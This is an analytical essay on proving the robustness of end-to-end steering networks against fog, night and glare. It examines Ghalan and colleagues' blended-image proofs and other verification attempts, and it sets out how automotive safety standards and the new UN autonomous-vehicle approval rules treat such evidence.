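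Ghalan and colleagues avoid both the formula and the generator. At each position on a simulated road, they render one image in clear conditions and another in fog, at night or in low sun, then blend them:

x(s) = clear + s(condition − clear), with s between 0 and 1

The network receives the clear image at s = 0 and the image under the full condition at s = 1. The set has one dimension, like a brightness change, but the image at s = 1 can include anything the simulator can draw, such as headlights or fog that thickens with distance. The images also form a straight line, which already contains every weighted average of its points, so the problem with rotations doesn't arise.

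The researchers turned to blending two images after other approaches failed. A physical fog formula matched CARLA's fog fairly well on the road area, explaining about 85% of the variation, but the network reacted far more strongly to the formula's fog, so images that look alike can evidently produce different steering. A collection of real photographs that paired bad-weather views with clear ones was unsuitable because the photographs in each pair came from separate drives and had different viewpoints. The researchers also had to leave out rain, because CARLA draws it with random variation over time, which two fixed images can't represent.

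### Small networks and one average for the whole lap

Ghalan and colleagues trained the networks by distillation, in which smaller "student" networks learn to reproduce the steering of a larger "teacher". They first trained the teacher, a PilotNet-class network, to imitate a conventional controller. They let it drive, and whenever it strayed they added the controller's correction for that view to the training data. They then trained the students on the teacher's steering and let them drive, collecting corrections in the same way.

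The researchers trained two students for each of two roads, a highway loop and an urban arterial. One student was trained only on clear conditions, and the other on a mixture of clear conditions, fog, night and low sun. The highway students have 5,152 and 15,456 ReLU units. The arterial was harder to drive and required students with 50,944 and 101,888 units, so the largest student has nearly as many as its teacher's roughly 107,000. For a given number of units, deeper networks had bounds 2.3 to 3.7 times as wide, so the researchers made the students shallow, with wide layers.

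For each position, they cut the range of s into 16 pieces and used CROWN, the bound-propagation method described earlier, to limit how far the steering could move from its value on the clear image. They kept the worst of the 16 results. With only four pieces, one case came out at 1.07 times the tolerance, which shows how much a loose bound can matter. They then averaged over all the positions on the lap, of which the arterial had 133. If Δᵢ(sᵢ) is the change in steering at position i, a proof requires

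|Δ₁(s₁) + Δ₂(s₂) + … + Δ₁₃₃(s₁₃₃)| / 133 ≤ 0.0120, for every choice of the strengths

The tolerance of 0.0120 is a fraction of the maximum steering angle of 70°, so it equals the 0.84° derived in the previous section. The strength can vary by position, so the set includes both patchy and uniform fog.

Each case took a few minutes on one graphics processor, about as long as driving it in the simulator. Testing ten strengths at each position would require running the network on only 1,330 images. Each position contributes separately to the average, so the worst combination takes the worst strength at each position. Ghalan and colleagues therefore overstate the proof's advantage when they point out that ten strengths at each position would mean 10¹³³ combinations, which would be impossible to drive or to sample. The proof's main contribution is to cover the strengths between those ten.

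### Sixteen cases on two roads

The table gives the largest cross-track error in each simulated drive and the result of the proof attempt. The car had 0.67 m of room on each side.

| Condition | Highway, clear-trained | Highway, mixed-trained | Arterial, clear-trained | Arterial, mixed-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 0.28 m, trivial | 0.12 m, trivial | 0.42 m, trivial | 0.40 m, trivial |
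| Fog | 0.40 m, proved | 0.11 m, proved | left lane, refused | 0.59 m, refused |
| Night | left lane, refused | 0.26 m, proved | left lane, refused | 0.30 m, refused |
| Low sun | left lane, refused | 0.16 m, proved | left lane, refused | 0.67 m, proved |

The four clear cases are trivial because they compare the clear image with itself. Among the other twelve, the car stayed in its lane in all five cases with a proof and left it in five of the seven without one. The proof results therefore match the drives in ten of the twelve cases.

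These twelve cases can't show that the proofs predict driving any better than a common-sense rule that accepts a network only in conditions included in its training. That rule would have been right in eleven of the twelve cases and wrong only about the clear-trained highway network in fog. It was bound to be right about the mixed-trained networks, because the researchers required them to drive well in all four conditions before attempting any proofs.

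Both disagreements involve the mixed-trained arterial network, one in fog and the other at night. It drove cleanly in both conditions, but some sequences of strengths push its average steering change to 1.18 times the tolerance in fog and 1.21 times at night. Ghalan and colleagues found these sequences by running the network, so the refusals aren't due to a loose bound that a better verification tool could tighten.

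It is unclear whether such sequences matter on a real road. Fog comes in patches, and a road with street lamps alternates between light and dark, but the strengths in these sequences push the steering the same way at every position, and nothing about weather would make it do that. The researchers' search found no single strength that broke the limit in either case when applied to the whole road. They could probably turn that search into a proof without much more computing, because they already have the 16 ranges for each position. They would only need to average these over the lap one piece at a time and then take the worst piece.

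There is also some reason to take the refusal in fog seriously. The researchers made sixteen more mixed-trained networks for the arterial and gave them a stricter driving test. None passed, and every network that reached the fog part of the test failed it. Even the teacher used 70% to 77% of the available room in fog.

### Failures the limit did not catch

The clear-trained arterial network had the most troubling results. Its average steering change was only 0.69 times the tolerance in full-strength fog and 0.37 times in full-strength low sun, yet the car left its lane on every lap in both conditions.

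Ghalan and colleagues explain this with intermediate strengths. The average change reaches 1.01 times the tolerance in fog at s = 0.41 and 1.87 times in low sun at s = 0.60, so they conclude that the failure lay between the test cases. But the failed laps ran at full strength throughout. The car never saw the intermediate images, so they can't have caused it to leave the lane. The method was right to reject these cases, but its reason for rejecting them doesn't explain the failures. A proof limited to full-strength low sun would have been mathematically correct, and the car would still have left the lane.

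The averaging is a likely cause. The positions are 1.6 seconds apart, or about 14 m, and the average covers more than three minutes of driving, whereas the tolerance is for an error that lasts 1.85 seconds. If the steering were wrong by ten times the tolerance at two neighbouring positions and perfect everywhere else, the average would be only 0.15 times the tolerance, although the car would be far outside its lane. Errors in opposite directions also cancel. A network that can't detect bends in fog may steer too straight, which is an error to the right on left-hand bends and to the left on right-hand ones.

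The researchers chose averaging because their first method, judging each network by its worst single frame, rejected networks that drove cleanly. An average over about two seconds would match the tolerance better than either method, but it would need positions much closer together. Using every control step instead of every eighth would take eight times as much computing, which still seems feasible.

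The car's own movement could also explain the failures. The proof covers only images from the recorded positions, and when a car drifts in fog, its camera soon captures images from other positions.

The tolerance also allots all 0.67 m to the disturbance, although the mixed-trained arterial network strayed 0.40 m from the centre in clear conditions. If only the remaining 0.27 m were available, the tolerance would be about 40% as large. This might be why that network used all the room in the lane in low sun, which was the proved case, but stayed within 0.30 m at night, which was the refused one.

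Some of the arterial results also depend heavily on the 1.85 seconds. Ghalan and colleagues based this figure on the steering bias at which highway laps began to fail, and reused it on the arterial. The highway results would be the same for a fairly wide range of values. On the arterial, shortening the time to 1.84 seconds would bring the 1.01 found in fog within the limit. At 1.5 seconds, the driver reaction time that the paper cites for comparison, the sequences that ruled out the mixed-trained network in fog and at night would also be within the limit.

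Speed matters even more. All the laps, including those on the highway, were at 20 mph. The tolerance would be much stricter at motorway speeds.

### Half a blend is not half the fog

The proof adds most to testing at strengths between 0 and 1, where the images are also least realistic. If full fog leaves 25% of the contrast at 50 m and about 6% at 100 m, then by the fog equation, fog of half the density leaves 50% and 25%. A blend with s = 0.67 also leaves 50% at 50 m, but it leaves 37.5% at 100 m, so it shows distant lane markings more clearly than real fog would. No value of s matches the half-density fog at both distances.

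The other conditions have similar problems. As the sun goes down, a shadow's edge moves across the road, but in a blend the shadow darkens in place. A blend of day and night shows daylight with the headlights at partial strength. CARLA can render thinner fog directly, so it would be easy to check whether the network steers the same way on a blend as on the rendered intermediate condition. The physical fog formula failed this kind of test.

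Nobody has yet run drives to test the failures predicted at intermediate strengths, either. Ghalan and colleagues call this evidence preliminary and plan to test it. On the highway, no single intermediate strength was worse than the full condition. On the arterial, the only network with a single intermediate strength outside the limit had already failed at full strength. The study therefore contains no example of a network that passes a drive in full fog and fails in thinner fog, the kind of failure that would make these proofs most valuable.

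### Two attempts that ran into trouble

A proof attempt at Maynooth University shows how much the choice of set matters. For *Creating a Formally Verified Neural Network for Autonomous Navigation* (2024), Bukhari, Flinkow and colleagues used 385 images from a small robot car to train a network to find the centre of a track made of Lego road plates. Judging by the layer sizes in the paper, the network has about 16,000 ReLU units, almost the same as the mixed-trained highway student.

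Using a norm ball gave a nearly useless result. When each pixel could change by up to 0.001, about a quarter of one brightness step, the calculated range for the track's centre ran from 9 to 107 across an image 112 pixels wide. At 0.01, the range covered the entire image. Training the network to satisfy the robustness condition made it better at resisting attacks but didn't narrow the range.

Bukhari and colleagues take the wide range as a sign that the network is sensitive to small changes. The network may be sensitive, but a loose bound would also produce a wide range. The ball has 12,544 independent inputs, whereas a fog blend has one. The network also contains max-pooling and tanh layers, which many tools handle badly or not at all, while Ghalan and colleagues restricted their student networks to ReLUs. Of the four older tools that the Maynooth group managed to install through a shared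 interface, two couldn't read the network, one stopped with an error and one returned "unknown". α,β-CROWN would have needed modification because it was set up for classifiers.

A production-scale network is harder to verify. *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks*, the study of an Audi network mentioned earlier, used a small extra network to recognise scenes such as a bend to the right. To keep the analysis manageable, the researchers left out most of the main network and analysed only its last layers. They limited the proof to the range of values they recorded near the output while the network processed its training images, which came from a stretch of German motorway.

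With this approach they proved that the network never suggests steering far to the left when the road bends to the right. They could not prove that it never suggests going straight on, which is the more plausible mistake, and they suspected a limitation of the network itself. For some other conditions they could not state the property to be proved. The extra network meant to recognise traffic in neighbouring lanes did little better than chance, probably because the last layers had already discarded that information.

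The Audi proof has one practical advantage over the fog proofs, because a simple monitor in the car can check whether the proof applies to each image. The proof holds only while the values near the output stay within the recorded range, and the monitor can give a warning when they don't. Ghalan and colleagues' proof covers blends of particular images from particular positions, and a car on the road would have no comparable way to tell whether its current image is one of those blends.

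## What the automotive safety standards ask for, and where a steering network does not fit

A proof that a steering network tolerates fog helps a manufacturer only if it supports a claim the manufacturer has to make, and for cars most of those claims come from industry standards. ISO 26262 covers faults in electronics and software, and ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise without a fault. ISO/PAS 8800 adapts both to artificial intelligence, and UL 4600 lists what a safety case for a self-driving vehicle has to discuss. Judging by ISO's introduction to ISO/PAS 8800 and published analyses of the other three, none of them limits how far a steering command may move when the image changes, specifies a perturbation set or requires a proof about a neural network. The developer makes those choices and has to justify them.

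### Tracing code back to a hazard

Under ISO 26262, engineers start by listing the hazards that a malfunction could cause, such as the car steering out of its lane. They give each hazard an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), from A for the lowest risk to D for the highest, and set a safety goal for it. They then break the goal down into requirements for the system, the hardware and the software, checking each stage against the one before. An assessor can trace a piece of code back to the hazard it helps to prevent.

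The software part of the standard regulates how carefully people develop software but sets no limit on how often that software may fail. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (Salay and Czarnecki, 2018) counts 83 methods in this part, from coding rules to types of test. The ASIL determines how strongly the standard recommends each one.

A steering network doesn't fit this process well because it has no complete specification. In place of written rules that can cover an unlimited number of images, it has examples of human driving that cover only the images in the training set. Reviewers also learn little from reading the implementation, because the network's weights are hard to interpret.

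Salay and Czarnecki estimated the effect of each problem, giving highly recommended methods double weight and averaging over the four ASILs. If engineers can interpret the implementation but have no specification, 50% of the verification methods and 52% of the testing methods still apply. If they have a specification but can't interpret the implementation, the figures are 26% and 97%. A steering network has both problems, so at most 26% of the verification methods and 52% of the testing methods should remain. "Verification" here includes reviews and inspections as well as mathematical proofs.

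*An Analysis of ISO 26262* (Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki, 2017) examined the 34 methods for individual software units in the standard's 2011 edition. About 40% of them, such as the rule against using one variable name for several purposes, have no equivalent for a learned component. Others carry over directly, such as testing boundary values or injecting faults by breaking a network's connections. But most of the highly recommended methods that carry over directly belong to the lower ASILs, so they help least with the highest-risk components.

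Radlak, Szczepankiewicz and colleagues (2019), in *Organization of machine learning based product development as per ISO 26262*, report from the same analysis that 70% of the highly recommended unit methods apply directly or after adaptation. This more favourable figure is hard to reconcile with the original finding that about 40% of the methods don't apply, regardless of how strongly the standard recommends them.

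Both figures are probably too generous for a steering network, because the analysis assumes that programmers write the overall architecture and use machine learning only inside individual units. An end-to-end network has no such units. Parts of a trained network may seem to do separate jobs, but retraining on slightly different data can rearrange them.

Salay and colleagues suggest that engineers can reduce the specification problem by writing partial specifications, such as a rule that a pedestrian is less than 9 feet tall, and checking them after training with a tool like Reluplex. The robustness condition is also a partial specification, because it limits how far the steering command may move but does not specify the correct command.

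### Hazards without a fault

When fog makes a steering network let the car drift out of its lane, the camera, computer and program may all be working as designed. ISO 21448 covers hazards that come from such design limits or from foreseeable misuse, such as a driver who stops watching the road. The first version, from 2019, covered driver assistance, and the 2022 edition extends to full automation.

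Engineers sort driving scenarios by whether they are known and whether the system handles them safely. They search for unknown unsafe scenarios and then try to make the known unsafe ones safe or sufficiently rare. *Practical Solutions for Machine Learning Safety in Autonomous Vehicles* (Mohseni, Pitale and colleagues, 2020) gives images unlike the training data as an example of unknown unsafe scenarios, and images from outside the operational design domain (the roads, weather and speeds the system is meant for) as an example of known unsafe ones.

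Ghalan and colleagues' network, trained in clear weather, left its lane in fog on the arterial road, so fog on that road is a known unsafe scenario for it. Engineers could retrain the network, add a sensor or exclude fog from the operational design domain. Excluding fog works only if the car can recognise it in time, and NHTSA suspects that Tesla's system often fails to recognise poor visibility.

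A proof can also make more scenarios known, because it covers the fog strengths between the simulated ones, but it can't reveal a danger in a condition that nobody thought to describe.

The standard does not specify how robust a network must be. *How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems?* (Tambon, Laberge and colleagues, 2021) found no strict criteria in the 2019 version for adversarial examples or for inputs unlike the training data. Salay and Czarnecki write that the standard considers performance limits in the hazard analysis and in vehicle tests but sets no requirements for developing the software. *AI and Functional Safety* (Simkin, 2023) lists the 2022 edition's annex section on machine learning among the relevant standards work.

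Deliberate attacks come under a separate security standard, ISO/SAE 21434. Mohseni and colleagues make the same division, treating adversarial changes as a security concern. This helps organise the work, but a steering network can fail in much the same way whether a road crew left a misleading line on the road or an attacker taped one there. Two teams working to different standards could each assume the other has covered the case.

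### ISO/PAS 8800 and a threshold chosen by the developer

The most relevant document is ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024). It is a publicly available specification, which needs less agreement than a full international standard. ISO explains in the introduction that AI has too many uses and changes too quickly for detailed process or product requirements. Developers instead write an assurance argument for their own project, and the document gives guidance on choosing metrics and thresholds, managing data, testing, and monitoring cars on the road. According to ISO's catalogue entry, it doesn't focus on the details of specific methods such as deep neural networks.

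Hawkins (2025), in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, works through an example for the British standards body BSI, using a network that detects stop signs in camera images. Hawkins starts with an acceptable number of missed stop signs per 1,000 miles, then uses the car's speed, its braking and the number of frames in which each sign appears to derive a requirement that the network detect the sign in 95% of frames within 80 metres. Two further requirements cover false detections and errors in position.

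Hawkins then combines the three into one score, mean average precision. The network has to score at least 0.90 across stated ranges of conditions, including four levels of fog from none to high, several glare angles, and signs up to half hidden. Both the 0.90 minimum and the conditions come from the example's own analysis, and another developer could justify different ones.

For fog, the example uses DeepCert, which can provide both test results and proofs for haze, as described in the previous section. The chosen network keeps its score above 0.90 up to a haze level of 0.5. This is probably a test result, because the score is an average over many images and DeepCert's published proofs concern small classifiers. Hawkins doesn't convert 0.5 into a visibility distance or match it to one of the four fog levels. The aim was to show that the network spots stop signs in fog at least as well as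 a competent human driver, but the example includes no measurements of human drivers.

A proof could still help developers meet the specification, which requires them to report any part of the input space where the network doesn't meet its requirements. If a proof covers haze only up to 0.5, developers can exclude thicker haze from the operational design domain or add another safeguard.

The same process is harder to apply to a steering network. People can label whether an image contains a stop sign, but the right steering command depends on where the car is and where it is going, and several commands may be acceptable. Other parts of Hawkins's driving system can also make up for a missed sign by combining detections from several frames and using information from other channels. A steering network has to meet the whole lane-keeping requirement on its own.

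### UL 4600 and the planned ISO 8800

UL 4600, first published in April 2020, is about the safety case. Radlak and colleagues describe the first edition as a set of topics that the developer of a fully automated vehicle must address. It recommends no particular technology and sets no performance or pass/fail criteria. A developer could therefore use a steering network and argue in the safety case that its behaviour in fog is acceptable, but the standard gives no number for an assessor to check that argument against.

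A general method for robustness proofs exists outside the automotive standards. ISO/IEC 24029-2, *Artificial intelligence (AI)* (2023), describes how to use formal methods on neural networks and distinguishes proofs, counterexamples and inconclusive results. Its companion report, ISO/IEC 24029-1 (2023), includes methods for finding the largest region around an input in which the output stays stable. ISO/PAS 8800 mentions 24029-1 as possible additional guidance but doesn't require developers to use it.

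ISO plans to replace ISO/PAS 8800 with a full standard in several parts. In February 2026 it marked the current document for revision, and on 7 October 2026 it registered the first two parts as new projects. *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1* (2026) will define the terms, and *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 2* (2026) will set general requirements that apply to any AI technology. Later parts can add detail for machine learning. A numerical limit for steering networks would not belong in either of the first two parts, so it would have to come in a later one, if at all.

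ISO began work on two supporting reports in June 2026. One is *Methods and metrics for evaluating road vehicle AI safety* (ISO, 2026), and the other will apply ISO/PAS 8800 to automotive examples (ISO, 2026). *AI-Enabled Road Vehicles*, a document from UNECE, the United Nations body that writes vehicle regulations, dates the full standard to 2029.

### Why test driving can't replace a robustness limit

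If the standards don't set a limit, a manufacturer might try to show that the car is safe by driving it far enough. Walther Wachenfeld and Hermann Winner of the Technical University of Darmstadt calculated that this would take about 6.62 billion km of testing, based on a rate of one fatal accident per 662 million km on German motorways.

The factor of ten allows for chance in the number of accidents. Over 6.62 billion km, a car exactly as safe as the average human driver would have ten fatal accidents on average, and a car twice as safe would have five. Under the Poisson distribution, which describes counts of rare independent events, the first car would have five or fewer about 7% of the time, so a count that low would be reasonable evidence that a car is safer than a human driver. A car twice as safe would achieve this about 62% of the time.

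The test can be shorter if the car has no fatal accidents. About 2 billion km (three times 662 million km) would then be enough for 95% confidence that the car is at least as safe as a human driver. But a car twice as safe as a human driver would average 1.5 fatal accidents over that distance, so it would pass only 22% of the time.

A thousand cars driving day and night at 100 km/h would need about seven and a half years to cover 6.62 billion km. Retraining the network during that time would weaken the evidence. Salay and colleagues point out that retraining can produce a network with a very different internal structure, even if it behaves similarly, so parts of an earlier safety assessment are hard to reuse. The weather proofs took a few minutes per case, so developers could repeat them after each change.

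Customers' cars could cover the distance much faster. The roughly 3.2 million Teslas in NHTSA's investigation would need less than two months if each drove 40 km a day with the system on. However, those cars are already on sale, and their drivers are supposed to correct the system's mistakes, so the results would measure the driver and the system together.

The total distance is also weak evidence of safety in rare conditions. Suppose 1% of the 6.62 billion km is driven in dense fog. At the average human accident rate, those 66 million km would produce 0.1 fatal accidents. A car with ten times that rate in fog would have only one fatal accident there on average, too few to notice reliably in a total of about five.

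Engineers can learn faster from events that are more common than serious accidents, such as lane departures or driver takeovers, and from simulation. They then have to show how those events relate to serious accidents, or that the simulator is realistic enough. No amount of ordinary driving would test how the network responds to sensor input computed to mislead it.

### Avoid end-to-end networks, supervise them or prove things about them

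Salay and colleagues recommended that ISO 26262 allow machine learning only inside individual components, and they advised against end-to-end networks such as PilotNet. One objection was that an end-to-end network has no architecture of separate components. They also mentioned evidence that it can, in some cases, need exponentially more training data than a system with a programmed structure. Radlak and colleagues left end-to-end steering out of their proposal for fitting machine learning into the standard.

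The advice is sound if the goal is to comply with ISO 26262 as written, but it isn't evidence that modular cars have fewer accidents. A modular car can also fail in fog if its lane detector does. The clearer advantage of a modular design is that engineers can check the detector's output before the car acts on it. Much of the industry has since moved towards end-to-end systems.

Some developers pair the learned driver with a separate safety layer, such as the conventional driving program in NVIDIA's planned in-car design. ISO 26262 supports the general idea by highly recommending independent parallel redundancy at ASIL D. Salay and colleagues also suggest a "safety envelope", a set of known safe behaviours from which the learned component may choose.

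Other researchers want proofs in the safety case. Ghalan and colleagues offer their proofs as one item of evidence among several, and Hawkins's example has a place for such evidence. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), a white paper with contributors from Airbus, Renault and Continental, lists robustness, verifiability and specifiability among seven main challenges for certifying machine learning. A proof doesn't help much if nobody can specify what the network should do.

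A safety layer can make a proof easier by limiting how long a steering error lasts. With the dimensions of the earlier example, a steering error lasting 1.85 seconds at 30 m/s must stay below about 0.075°. If a safety layer reliably ended every error within half a second, the tolerance would rise to about 1.0°, or 0.5° with room for the car to straighten up. A proof that is infeasible at 0.075° might well be possible at 0.5°. The larger tolerance is valid only if the layer keeps working in the conditions that the proof covers.

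### What a layer with the same camera can catch

The simplest safety layer limits the steering command without using the camera. Capping the car's sideways acceleration at 3 m/s², for example, would stop a violent swerve, but a car steering at the cap would still drift 0.67 m in about 0.7 seconds. A constant error of 0.075° at 30 m/s produces a sideways acceleration of only 0.39 m/s², so the cap would never take effect.

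A second program that finds the lane lines can catch this slow drift. If it uses the same camera, it protects mainly against mistakes specific to the steering network, such as having learned to handle a bend poorly. It may also resist some attacks, since Deng and colleagues' perturbations rarely transferred from one steering network to another. But an attacker who knows about both programs could try to fool both at once.

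The second program can't recover lane lines that glare has hidden from the camera. A misleading mark on the road can also fool both programs, as the dirty-road patch did with openpilot's lane lines and its fallback path. The table gives the likely protection from each kind of layer, assuming the layer works.

| Problem | Limit on steering | Second program, same camera | Second program, other sensors |
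|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden large swerve | Reduces it | Yes, if the lane is visible | Yes, if it can locate the lane |
| Slow drift on a clear road | No | Yes | Yes, if it can locate the lane |
| Attack computed for the steering network alone | Only large swerves | Often | Usually |
| Fog or glare hiding the lane | No | May raise an alarm but can't find the lane | Partly |
| False lane line on the road | No | Probably not | Yes, with an accurate map and position |

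Radar can detect the car ahead in fog, but it can't detect painted lane lines, so it would help prevent collisions more than lane departures. The layer also has to be able to override the learned driver, which the undamaged lidar in the *AD²* simulations could not do.

A small overlap between the two programs' failures can remove most of the benefit of adding the second program. Suppose the steering network makes a dangerous mistake once in 10,000 km. If the programs fail independently and the second misses 1% of those mistakes, one goes uncaught every million km. If instead a tenth of the mistakes come from images that both programs get wrong, and the second program misses 1% of the rest, one goes uncaught about every 92,000 km, or about 11 times as often.

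A layer can also monitor the steering network instead of steering. Mohseni and colleagues describe a monitor for PilotNet in which a second network learns to predict PilotNet's error from a map of the image regions that influence PilotNet. They also discuss a method that runs PilotNet 128 times on each frame with random parts switched off and measures how much the steering commands vary. At ten frames a second, that would take 1,280 runs a second.

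### From a proved bound to a safety claim

Suppose a developer wants to claim that fog won't make the car leave its lane on a certain road at speeds up to 20 mph. A proved bound could support this claim through the following steps.

1. The hazard analysis sets how far the car may stray, for example 0.67 m to either side.
2. Engineers convert this distance into a tolerance on the steering command, such as 0.84° for 1.85 seconds. They reserve some of the room for the network's errors in clear weather.
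3. They describe fog as a perturbation set and show that it contains the images the camera would record in real fog.
4. A verification tool proves that the command stays within the tolerance for every image in the set, over periods short enough to match the tolerance.
5. Engineers show that the positions and images they checked represent the rest of the road.
6. Closed-loop tests show that the network steers well in clear conditions and corrects small drifts, which the proof doesn't cover.
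7. Engineers confirm that the car uses the same weights, image processing and arithmetic as the proof, and they repeat the proof after retraining.

The fourth step is the strongest, although the tools can contain bugs. The seventh is mostly careful engineering, and ISO/PAS 8800 already requires developers to evaluate differences between the development environment and the computer in the car.

The fifth step is harder, but statistics can help. If the proof succeeds on all 300 images drawn at random from the road, developers can be 95% confident that it would succeed on at least 99% of such images. It could still fail on one image in a hundred, which is one every ten seconds at ten frames a second. Random selection matters because 300 consecutive frames would show only half a minute of driving.

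The third step is the weakest. A proof can cover every image in a set, but it can't show that the set contains what a real camera will record. A mistake at this step is also easy to miss, because leaving harmful images out of the set makes the proof easier and the result looks just as convincing.

Ghalan and colleagues' blended images have this problem in two ways, because they are unrealistic for thinner fog and the full-strength fog comes from a simulator. Comparing the images with photographs of real fog would help, but their trial of a physical fog formula showed that a close visual match isn't enough.

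## What vehicle approval law checks

The standards leave each developer to decide how robust a steering network has to be. At vehicle approval, someone outside the company can reject that decision. In June 2026 the United Nations forum that writes vehicle regulations adopted the first global rules for fully autonomous vehicles. They require the manufacturer to show that its safety organisation, safety case and test evidence are adequate. Judging by the session reports and published summaries, the rules do not limit how far a steering command may move when the image changes. Systems that only assist a driver come under other rules, which rely on the driver to catch steering errors.

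### Permission before sale, or checks afterwards

Under type approval, a manufacturer needs an authority's permission before it can sell a vehicle type. EU law, as reproduced by Eurlexa (2021), defines type approval as the procedure by which an authority certifies that a type of vehicle, system or component meets the relevant requirements. The manufacturer submits documents and sample vehicles, and a testing organisation often does much of the checking for the authority. The approval covers every vehicle of that type.

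Under self-certification in the United States, the manufacturer declares that its vehicles meet the federal safety standards and can sell them without waiting for approval. NHTSA can test cars on sale, investigate suspected defects and order recalls. The federal standards include no test of how well an automated system steers, so evidence of a weakness is likely to come from cars already on the road, as in the agency's investigation of Tesla's system in poor visibility.

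With type approval, an assessor can ask about fog before the first customer drives the car, but this helps only if the assessor knows what to ask for and can judge the answer. Under a 1958 UN agreement, manufacturers can sell an automated vehicle from one member country in the others without further checks, according to an AFP report in The Korea Herald. If one authority accepts weak evidence about steering in fog, the car could go on sale in dozens of countries.

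### Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation No. 26

On 24 June 2026 the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations adopted the same technical rules in two forms. UN Regulation No. 185 falls under the 1958 agreement and leads to type approval with mutual recognition. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 falls under a 1998 agreement that includes the United States, Canada and China and has no mutual recognition. According to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), each country in the 1998 agreement is expected to start bringing some or all of a global regulation into its own law, and must explain in writing if it decides it can't. A country can do this through type approval or self-certification, according to *The UN GTR for ADS* (2026), an article by the vehicle-security company AUTOCRYPT.

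The rules cover automated driving systems, which perform the whole driving task while switched on. Only some of these systems need a person ready to take over. Regulation No. 185 applies to cars, buses, lorries and some light vehicles, according to *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) from GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulations and summarises the papers behind them.

Manufacturers must run a safety management system, a set of procedures for finding and controlling risks from design to retirement, and submit it to audits. They also write a safety case for the vehicle. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) lists virtual, track and real-world testing as the required sources of evidence. Once the vehicles are on the road, manufacturers must monitor their performance and report problems. Each vehicle must also record safety-relevant data.

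According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, the vehicles must be at least as safe as a competent human driver. But in a July 2026 proposal for the official guidance, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs (2026), the competent and careful driver is a general concept, and manufacturers are asked to explain how they apply it. A manufacturer would therefore decide how well a careful human should be expected to steer in fog, and how to show that its network steers as well.

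This flexibility is deliberate. Japan's representative told the World Forum in March 2026 that the rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and in-service reporting than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) also says the global regulation avoids a single, bright-line performance metric.

### Why the date is January 2027

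Reports differ on when the rules take effect. UN News and ERTICO's *UNECE adopts first ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* both gave a date roughly one month after the vote. The secretary of GRVA, the UN working party that drafted the rules, told AFP he expected them to take effect in January 2027.

The formal notice for Regulation No. 185 (United Nations, 2026) is dated 30 July 2026 and gives member countries six months to object. Unless more than one-fifth of them do, the regulation will be adopted and enter into force on the same day, which should be about 30 January 2027. Stopping it would take objections from 13 of the 62 members, which seems unlikely because no country that took part in the June vote opposed it.

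The interval is also normal. GlobalAutoRegs' *WP.29* (2026) gives 20 October as the expected date for new regulations adopted in March 2026, about seven months later. The notice went out roughly one month after the June vote.

The global regulation, by contrast, does not affect what a manufacturer may sell in a country until that country puts it into national law.

The official guidance may arrive after Regulation No. 185 takes effect. GRVA's workshop aimed to submit it in November 2026 for adoption in March 2027, so assessors who receive an application in February 2027 may have to work from a draft. GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* (2026) describes a table that sets the regulatory text beside explanations and examples, including some on how to judge whether a simulation is credible.

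### What an assessor sees of the network

For a steering network, the evidence on fog might consist of a stated visibility limit, simulated drives, a few drives on a track or a foggy road, and an argument that these are enough. The authority can also run confirmatory tests. The published descriptions of this process cover the vehicle, the company and the evidence, but don't mention inspecting the network's weights.

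An assessor would struggle to search for the network's worst case without its weights or the ability to query it thousands of times, and only the manufacturer can easily provide either. To go beyond ordinary test drives, the assessor would have to ask the manufacturer to run the attack or supply a proved bound, and then decide whether the perturbation set was reasonable.

A simulation's credibility also needs more careful checking for a steering network than for a human driver. A simulation can look right and still be poor evidence, as with Ghalan and colleagues' fog formula. Comparing the network's commands on real and simulated images of the same road would be more useful than judging how realistic the images look.

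The rules deal with degraded sensors at least partly through general requirements about the limits of operation. A UK discussion paper from September 2026 lists faults and leaving the operational design domain among the reasons for a car to enter a "mitigated risk condition", such as stopping in its lane or on the shoulder. If the manufacturer excludes dense fog from the operational design domain, the car has to detect dense fog and respond. If the manufacturer allows light fog but the steering network steers badly in it, neither reason applies, because the camera is working and the car is within its limits. The safety case therefore has to show that the network can steer in light fog.

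The rules treat end-to-end systems much like any others. GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2025) lists a paper clarifying the draft's statement on the use of artificial intelligence, so the drafters did consider the subject. But end-to-end systems are still on the list of work for the next phase, from 2026 to 2029, and Japan's proposal treats specific requirements for them as a question for the future.

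Another UK paper identifies a more basic problem in Regulation No. 185, which contains requirements with no specific assessment and assessments with no matching requirement. It lists aligning, simplifying or removing the assessment section as options. These may be largely drafting problems, but where the regulation doesn't say how to assess a requirement, the individual authority has to decide much of that itself.

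The UK and its approval authority, the VCA, are also considering whether to allow automated driving systems to be approved separately from the car. A company that sells the same learned driving system to several carmakers would then not have to repeat the whole assessment for each one. The proposal acknowledges that some information might be withheld and that legal responsibility could be unclear. It would keep some validation in the complete vehicle, which matters for steering because the same command turns different cars by different amounts.

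### What reporting after approval can reveal

In-service reporting can find failures that the tests missed. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the guidance includes reporting templates and thresholds for what counts as a critical occurrence. The thresholds matter because a car may drift 0.6 m in fog and then recover, with no crash to report.

The European Commission has tested indicators that could reveal danger before a crash. It used recordings of human driving that included 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes, and measured how well each indicator separated crashes from normal driving. The distance to the vehicle ahead scored 0.883, and the time to collision at current speeds scored 0.832. Given a random crash and a random stretch of normal driving, distance ranks the crash as more dangerous about 88% of the time, and time to collision does so about 83% of the time.

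Both indicators concern the vehicle ahead, so they would probably miss a car drifting out of its lane on an empty road. Cross-track error would be a better indicator for a steering network. But if the car measures it with the same camera that the fog has affected, the record may wrongly show the car in the middle of its lane.

### Assisted driving and the inattentive driver

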